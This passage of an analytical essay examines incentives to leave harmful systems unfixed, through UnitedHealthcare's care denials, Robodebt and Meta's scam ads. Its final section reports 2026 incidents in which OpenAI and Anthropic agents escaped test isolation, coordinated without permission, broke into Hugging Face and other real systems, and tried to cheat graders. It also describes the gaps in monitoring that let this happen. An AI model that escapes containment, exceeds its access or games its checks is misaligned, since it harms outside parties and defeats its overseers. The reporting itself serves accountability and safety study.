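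| Year | All three types of facility | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

These rates imply about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,000 in 2022. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators received just the overall rate, so they could not have seen the change.

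The timing fits the accusation against nH Predict, because naviHealth started managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in 2021, making 2022 its first full year. But the subcommittee could not establish how many denials the tool caused. The rates are based on requests for advance approval, whereas the complaint is largely about coverage that ended during a stay. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 said that a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement for a patient. The company told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions and that the document was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

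The subcommittee did find minutes showing that a different automated system had raised the denial rate in tests. According to the minutes, the rate rose because of evidence human reviewers had missed.

The other insurers' figures also weaken the case that the tool caused the increase. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet the share of requests for skilled nursing facilities that it denied fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS denied 19.7% of such requests in 2022, well above UnitedHealthcare's 12.6%. UnitedHealthcare's own policies and targets may therefore explain more of the increase in its denial rate than the software.

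Not every denial is harmful. Some studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients received less care after leaving the hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and recovered at least as well. Someone has to review individual cases to tell how many denials were mistakes.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on an internal appeal or by a federal administrative law judge. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. UnitedHealth denies it and adds, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), that the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

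Even if the 90% figure is correct, it covers only denials that someone appealed and leaves out every request that the insurer approved. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so appealed denials should contain a higher share of mistakes than denials overall.

A better estimate comes from the health department's inspector general, who reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. The subcommittee reports that 13% of them met Medicare's rules. The two percentages can both be right. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 130 of them wrong, and 100 patients appeal. If 90 of those patients were wrongly denied and the reviewers judge every case correctly, the insurer loses 90% of appeals even though 87% of its denials were right. The other 40 wrong denials stand because nobody appealed them.

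The 13% rate covers many insurers and all kinds of care. The inspector general found that wrongful denials were especially likely for care after a hospital stay, so the rate for that care may be higher. At 13%, about 9,700 of UnitedHealthcare's 74,000 denials in 2022 would have been wrong.

Appeals are an imperfect test of the original decisions. A patient may win because a doctor sends records that the insurer had not seen, which doesn't mean the original decision was careless. A patient may also lose despite needing the care. At least four of the people named in the complaint lost appeals, despite its claim that almost everyone wins.

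### What happens when few people appeal

Patients who lose insurance cover at least get a letter, but they are often old, ill and recovering from an injury, and the appeals process has five levels. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of people appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. The subcommittee reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed fewer than 10% of denied requests in 2022.

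In a hypothetical case, an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 nursing-facility stays and pays for home visits instead, saving $12,743 each time, the difference between the two average costs given earlier. If patients appeal at the rate given in the complaint and every appeal succeeds, the insurer pays for two stays and keeps the savings on the other 998.

| Share of patients who appeal | Denials reversed | Denials that stand | Savings kept | Fine per reversal that would cancel the savings |
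|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 998 | $12.7m | $6.4m |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | $11.5m | $115,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | $6.4m | $12,700 |

Even with 50 times as many appeals, the insurer would still keep 90% of the savings. An insurer that loses an appeal only has to pay for care it already owed. In the decision rule, *q* is the share of patients who appeal and *L* is only the original bill. Apart from the cost of handling appeals and any damage to its reputation, denying care can't leave the insurer worse off than paying for it. Only an additional penalty would change that, and it would have to be larger when appeals are rarer.

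Because few denials are appealed, the insurer also learns less about its mistakes. A wrong denial that nobody challenges looks the same as a correct one, so a manager who judges the system by its reversals would see two mistakes in 1,000 decisions and might sincerely think it worked well.

UnitedHealthcare noticed that its denials were often overturned. In December 2022 a group of employees met to discuss using machine learning on naviHealth's cases. According to an email about the follow-up meeting, the company had "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after a hospital stay. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision early and so avoid the appeal. One of its ideas was to flag cases similar to ones that patients had already appealed. This might have led to better decisions in the flagged cases, but a system trained to find likely appeals would do little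 for people who were treated just as badly and were unlikely to appeal.

Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily secure a patient's cover either. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, had emergency leg surgery in August 2023. According to the complaint, an outside reviewer restored her cover on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent a new denial the day before. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth had a policy of issuing a new denial after each successful appeal, which the company denies.

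The best evidence of *R*, the revenue given up by making a fix, comes from CVS. According to an internal presentation, denying inpatient care saved the company more than $660m in 2018. In 2022 CVS put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". UnitedHealthcare announced in 2023 that it would cut its own prior authorisations by nearly 20%, but the subcommittee found that the cuts did not cover care after a hospital stay.

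### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent weeks in a nursing facility before he could begin physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying further days there were not medically necessary. His appeals failed. The complaint says his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023, which comes to roughly $150,000.

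His estate and other patients sued in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two contract-based claims survived, which depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents. Those documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court must therefore consider whether the company kept that promise, and could decide the case without measuring the tool's accuracy.

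In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). But he refused the plaintiffs' requests for the source code, the underlying data and some financial information (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). Without the data, the plaintiffs will find it hard to replace the 90% claim with a proper error rate.

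The plaintiffs also contend that members overpaid for their cover (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. If the defence succeeds, *L* could be small even if the company broke its promise. As of 12 October 2026, nearly three years after the original complaint, Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed no ruling on the merits or on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

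### New rules on denials

Federal rules have changed faster than the lawsuit has progressed. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. They may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must have a committee that oversees prior authorisation. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, added guidance that insurers may use AI to help predict how long a patient will stay but must base their decision on that patient's own circumstances.

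CMS also planned audits in 2024 of insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. Humana told investors it expected to approve more inpatient requests because of the new rules, which suggests the rules had some effect. However, the AI guidance does not explain how an insurer should stop a forecast from swaying its reviewers. CMS has declined to make insurers disclose which AI tools they use in these decisions, judging that the benefit did not justify the extra work. In August 2024 it proposed collecting denial figures for each type of care, which would reveal an increase like UnitedHealthcare's.

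### Robodebt: a government with the same incentive

A public body that wants to save money can behave in much the same way. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described how the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. The system treated the difference as undeclared income and left the person to disprove the debt.

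Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method did not comply with the law. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts for the same reason. The department accepted these losses without appealing to the level where the tribunal published its decisions, so it could keep sending demands to everyone else. The Lokken complaint alleges that UnitedHealth uses a similar tactic, usually paying patients who reach an administrative law judge so that no case goes higher. UnitedHealth denies this too.

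Robodebt was much more visible than nH Predict. By early 2017 its victims were telling their stories in the national press, but the government had counted on large savings and kept the scheme going for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt had no lawful basis. It later settled a class action and repaid hundreds of thousands of people.

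## Scam advertising at Meta: a fix that worked and was cut back

How far money influenced UnitedHealth's denials is still disputed, but staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, estimated in internal documents what the company earned from scam ads, the fines it expected to pay, and how much revenue it could give up to remove more of the ads. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described these documents in Reuters articles in November and December 2025, which the Pulitzer Prizes have republished among their winning entries.

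The documents are a leaked selection from Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, and cover about four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said they "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Outsiders can't check his claim, because they have seen only the parts that Reuters reported. A memo may also record a proposal that never became policy.

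Users lose money to scam ads but pay Meta nothing. Meta's customers are the advertisers, who include some of the scammers. In one scheme, ads on Facebook and Instagram led people into WhatsApp groups where fake advisers persuaded them to buy shares at inflated prices. The FBI seized $214m of the proceeds. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) links those scams to more than $50bn in losses. The one-third estimate covers Meta's platforms as a whole, so it presumably includes scams that began with a private message rather than an ad.

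### How the system treats a suspected scammer

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. A likely scammer who scores lower can stay but has to pay more for ads. Another system chooses who sees each ad, based on users' interests, so people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as a failure of AI, under the title *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025).

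A high threshold for bans protects honest advertisers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being scammers, and its scores are accurate. Banning them all would remove 800 scammers and 200 honest businesses, some of which may depend on Facebook for customers. A threshold of 95% makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much damage as leaving 19 scammers alone. Meta loses revenue whether it bans an honest advertiser or a scammer, while victims bear most of the losses when it leaves a scammer alone. A company that had to cover those losses would probably choose a lower threshold, or demand proof of identity from everyone with a suspicious score.

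Meta charges the higher prices through the auction in which advertisers compete for space. In a simplified example, the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid, and a shoe shop bids $10. A scammer willing to pay $18 would normally win for about $10. If Meta requires suspects to beat the shop by 50%, this scammer still wins but pays about $15, while a scammer willing to pay only $12 loses to the shop. Scam ads become rarer, but Meta earns more from the ones that remain. The scammers who can afford the higher price are likely to be those who take the most from their victims. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

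Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already caught. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times. Some bigger customers collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

### The sums in the documents

The table sets the main figures that Reuters reported beside Meta's replies.

| Subject | What the documents contain | Meta's reply |
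|---|---|---|
| Ads for scams and banned goods | A projected 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16bn | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads |
| Scam ads with higher legal risk | $3.5bn in revenue every six months, against expected penalties of up to $1bn, and a decision to act only when regulation was imminent | Acting only when forced is not company policy |
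| Limit on enforcement, first half of 2025 | No action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135m | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Planned share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods | 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027 | Meta fights scams aggressively, and user reports of scam ads fell 58% in 18 months |

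Meta declined to give Reuters a corrected figure for the first row, but told the technology newsletter Platformer that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue (*Meta has a scam problem*). Both figures could be right, because the 10.1% also includes illegal casinos and banned medical products.

Staff wrote these estimates before or during the company's decisions, so they are the kind of independent evidence the decision rule needs. Meta regarded fines for scam ads as certain, which puts *q* close to 1 and *q* × *L* at no more than $1bn. The legally riskier scam ads alone brought in $7bn a year. Even if Meta paid $1bn in fines every six months, it would collect three and a half times as much from these ads.

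*R* is lower than $7bn, though, because when Meta bans a scammer, the next bidder gets the space. If the scammer was paying $10 and the next advertiser would pay $9, the ban costs Meta only $1.

The documents contain a more useful estimate for one fix, verifying the identity of every advertiser. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2bn and lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5bn, so the lost revenue could reach $7.9bn and *C* + *R* could reach $9.9bn. At that level, *M* would have to be almost $9bn to justify verification commercially, even if verification prevented every fine.

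*M* was not zero. Rob Leathern, a former senior director at Facebook, told Lazarus that ads work less well for every advertiser when people stop trusting them. But this loss builds up slowly, and Meta seems to have responded mainly to the part that was easy to see. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands. Those scams threatened to upset public figures and advertisers.

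The 0.15% limit is harder to interpret. It covered revenue from honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake as well as revenue from scams. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious." Yet Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from banned ads by 2.8 percentage points during 2025, nearly 19 times the limit. The limit is compatible with that plan if honest ads would replace most of the lost revenue, if other teams were going to make most of the cuts, or if the limit was as loose as Stone says. Even a loose limit gives a team a reason to stop early, much as OpenAI's growth target discouraged further corrections that might lose users.

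The planned reductions were also smaller in dollars than as a share of revenue, because Meta was growing. Its revenue reached $201bn in 2025, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. At that year's target of 7.3%, banned ads would bring in about $14.7bn, compared with the projected $16bn for 2024. If revenue grows as quickly in 2026, Meta could meet that year's 6% target and still earn about $14.7bn from these ads.

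### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4bn from these advertisers in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. It calculated that about 19% of that money, or more than $3bn, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

The fraud usually came from smaller businesses that bought ads through 11 big agencies and the resellers beneath them, not from the largest Chinese advertisers, the online retailers Shein and Temu. The agencies had a privilege that kept their ads running after Meta's software flagged them, until a member of staff reviewed them. That review could take days or never happen. According to one document, this gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives".

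Horwitz tested the arrangement in November 2025. He told three resellers that he wanted to run banned ads, and each set up an account for him for $30 or less. His ads, which offered a return of 10% a week (more than 14,000% a year, compounded), reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool suggested improving them with new pictures and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

In 2024 Meta created a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of that year the team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from the country. Then, according to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). The company disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 banned ads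 had risen to about 16% of revenue from China.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its end. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. In a Threads post that Lazarus quotes, Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. Reuters could not establish what role Zuckerberg played. None of these replies contradicts the three percentages, and a global campaign against scams would not explain why the share from China nearly doubled.

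The episode is unusually good evidence that a fix worked, because the problem shrank when Meta applied the fix and grew when Meta withdrew it. However, the share of banned ads could also have risen without any increase in scams if honest Chinese companies bought fewer ads in 2025. Shein and Temu together spent about $17m a day in 2024, roughly a third of Meta's revenue from China. If both had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to about 14%, so their departure could not explain the whole rise to 16%. Scammers may also have become more active everywhere, as Stone argued, and three measurements are too few to rule that out.

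Meta's experience with new Chinese agencies suggests that its own decisions contributed to the problem. It stopped verifying these agencies in 2023 because they were causing so much harm, then lifted the ban in 2024 to "unlock" revenue. The newly verified agencies brought in advertising worth $240m a year, and Meta found that half of it broke the rules. It reimposed the ban late in 2024.

For a company of Meta's size, *C* was small because the fix needed one team and mostly existing tools. *R* was much larger. Ten percentage points of $18.4bn is about $1.8bn a year, or $900m every six months, before counting revenue from any replacement ads. The six-month figure is nearly seven times the $135m that enforcement staff could give up in the first half of 2025 under the disputed limit.

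Later documents describe the trade-off more openly. In February 2025 managers dropped the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from other countries and decided to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said Meta did this to focus on the most dangerous scams worldwide. In May, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28m of banned ads in a month, mostly under the agencies' special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8m of the $28m, but first wanted to check that the ad growth staff had no objection. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

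### Cleaning up the searches that regulators used

Meta runs a public, searchable database of its ads called the Ad Library. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to judge how well Meta was handling scams, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. Soon they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and then none for four days. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement.

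Both Reuters and Stone say that Meta deleted the scam ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so users in Japan stopped seeing them too. The claim that Meta hid scam ads from regulators is therefore only partly right. Stone argues that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. But suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would remove only 5% of the scam ads, but the same searches would then find none.

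According to Reuters, staff described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used similar methods in other countries. Meta therefore seems to have removed real scams but chosen them partly to spoil an outside test. The damage to *q* could outweigh the benefit to users, because a regulator who sees a clean sample has less reason to impose a fix for everything else.

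### What Taiwan could make Meta do

Taiwan's regulators were stricter. After Meta failed to satisfy earlier demands, they told it to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta was earning about $342m a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its rules, so fines for 1,900 ads would have equalled a year of that revenue. Staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than all of Meta's profits in Taiwan. The company rushed to comply before the deadline.

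Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam ads fell by 96% and scam ads impersonating people fell by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. A gap is to be expected because the ministry counted particular kinds of scam over a longer period and had also introduced its own scanning software and a reporting website. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

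Some of the harm moved to other countries. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the advertiser's other target countries. Staff noted that the revenue and the harm had shifted. The shift lowered *R* for Meta, since it recovered much of the lost income, but it exposed people in countries with weaker rules to more harm.

Staff concluded that verification would have to be global to reduce scams rather than move them elsewhere. They thought Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks, and planned to announce a worldwide programme in the first half of 2025. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The reasons are not in the documents. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside stronger measures.

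### Changes to advertiser checks

Meta has since moved some way towards the fix it had turned down. In March 2026, it said that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (*Meta Launches New Anti-Scam Tools*, Meta, 2026). The figure for 2024 was 55%. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said that verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". Meta says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

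If Meta classifies those businesses correctly, this is a sensible way to save money. But 10% of its 2025 revenue is about $20bn, more than the disputed estimate of its 2024 revenue from scams and banned goods. Scammers will also have a strong reason to pose as one of those businesses, such as an ice cream shop.

Meta's evidence of progress is mainly its own counts. It says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. Removals could rise because enforcement improved or because scammers submitted more ads. The 58% drop in user reports is more encouraging, but people may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week. Those reports concerned scammers who sent messages, so the response to reports about ads may have been better.

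Meta did worse in an outside test in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's cybersecurity response team, reported 122 scam ads to Meta, which refused to remove 106, removed 10, and did not answer about the other six, according to RMF24's *Fałszywe reklamy na Facebooku i Instagramie. Polska alarmowała ws. Brzoski, KE ogłasza*. The sample is small and may have contained ads that were hard to judge. Meta said at the time that over the previous year it had removed about 137,000 fraudulent ads originating in Poland.

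### Lawsuits and regulators

Several plaintiffs are now suing to make Meta pay for scam ads. Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* reports that the Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in California in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue. The state alleges that Meta helped create and target the ads while telling the public that it worked hard to stop them, according to the attorney general's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says the attorney general refused to discuss its protections.

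The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a US law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what advertisers and other third parties post. Meta's AI tools could weaken that protection. In an earlier case brought by scam victims, a judge declined at an early stage to apply Section 230 because, if the allegations were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads. The judge later dismissed the case after finding that federal securities law overrode the claims (TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud* describes both rulings). A feature that writes more persuasive ads may therefore raise both Meta's revenue and its *q*.

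Rhode Island relies on a law against deceptive trade practices, so much of its case concerns what Meta told consumers. The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25bn after a jury found that the company had misled consumers about the privacy of their data, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. If that order stands, it will be 25 times the most that Meta expected to pay over scam ads.

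Litigation has already led Meta to accept limits on teenagers' use of its apps. Dozens of states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and misleading the public about the risks, and four of them were preparing to seek nearly $200bn in penalties, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. Users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta will also mute most notifications at night and during school, hide the number of likes, and accept an independent auditor. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17bn over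 ten years, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18bn, including a separate deal with Texas. About $5.3bn of this depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports this, since time limits directly reduce engagement and Meta agreed to them only after the trial began. Still, the full $18bn averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, and the company can keep its personalised recommendations.

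The greatest pressure over scam ads now comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of them breaks the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission said that Meta had "failed to learn from previous experiences", because it had identified the risk and left it largely unchanged (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The Commission wants better identity checks on advertisers, easier reporting for users and more cooperation with banks. Antena 3's *Uniunea Europeană acuză Meta că nu își protejează utilizatorii de reclamele înșelătoare* reports that officials are also asking whether Meta's business model discourages it from acting. Meta rejects the finding and can respond before the Commission decides.

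The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12bn on Meta's 2025 revenue, more than the $9.9bn that universal verification might have cost in its first year. But Meta would pay such a fine once, whereas it would lose the revenue from unverified advertisers every year.

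## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: costly pauses and repeated failures

Few of the people who lost money to scam ads could put pressure on Meta. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission. Some of those systems belonged to technology companies and governments, which are much better placed than scam victims to notice an intrusion and complain. Both developers stopped commercially important work while they made repairs, but another OpenAI agent escaped less than a month after the company restarted its largest training run.

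The worst incident happened during testing. To check how much a new model could help a criminal hacker, developers give it hacking exercises on isolated computers, with some safeguards off to measure its full ability. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped that isolation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their exercises. The cycle of finding and fixing failures normally begins with a release, but a capable agent can harm outsiders before then.

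### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, shows that the company had several chances to prevent it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking exercise but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking exercises on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July.

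The managers who handled the July failure did not know how much the agents were communicating, so they repaired the service without correcting the behaviour that had damaged it. One team had noticed the problem weeks earlier, but the people with the authority to act had not understood what it meant.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after an alarm about its own systems, which the agents had also attacked. It disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

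Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its most important training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these exercises. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions. Customers therefore had protection that the internal tests lacked. Testers had a good reason to remove safeguards that limit what a model can do, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, which can record an agent's behaviour without restricting it.

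METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any of the exercises, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. OpenAI later found that this could not have raised their scores, because its scoring software did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat.

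The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a METR text reposted by beSpacific. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader of the report on the forum LessWrong still objected to the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

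OpenAI's own analysis suggests that better isolation would be only part of a fix, and that the company also had to change what its training rewarded. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded some of them. Impossible tasks made this worse. Of the 898 hacking exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

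### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first shut down work on the model behind most of the break-in. By 23 July it had stopped all the work it knew of on that family of models, and on 29 July it found and stopped one remaining version. The shutdown cost little in lost sales because the model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Later pauses affected future products.

| What the company stopped | When | What happened next |
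|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Work resumed with tighter isolation and more monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it but held back some smaller experiments |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | August | Tests resumed under new rules by 31 August |
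| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed, but some were still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI shelved it |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a company spending $500m a year on computing for such work would spend about $100m more on monitoring. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August, according to one unnamed source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security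 lapses for years*.

The August pause also covered work on Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces very hard or impossible exercises and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the break-in, tried to attack them in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra never did, which is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

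Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that a pause should last as long as a company needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety. But OpenAI set the standard itself and decided when it had met it.

### Anthropic's repairs before and after July

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were working in an outside partner's test environment. Their instructions said it had no internet connection, but it had been connected by mistake. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model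 internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models. The models seem to have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now wants partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every test, confirm that each exercise is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time.

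Anthropic did much of its costly work before these disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

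Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible, to find out what flawed training can do. In simulations, that model broke out of its isolated computer and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents.

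The spring repairs were incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic had also focused on its own training and internal agents and paid less attention to tests run by partners, where the three incidents happened.

Anthropic's post of 31 August showed that it had paused some training too, so it differed less from OpenAI than it had seemed to in public. It had appeared less willing to slow down because, in August, it published a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

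### Another escape in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run gained limited internet access through a configuration error and used that access to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI says it contained the incident.

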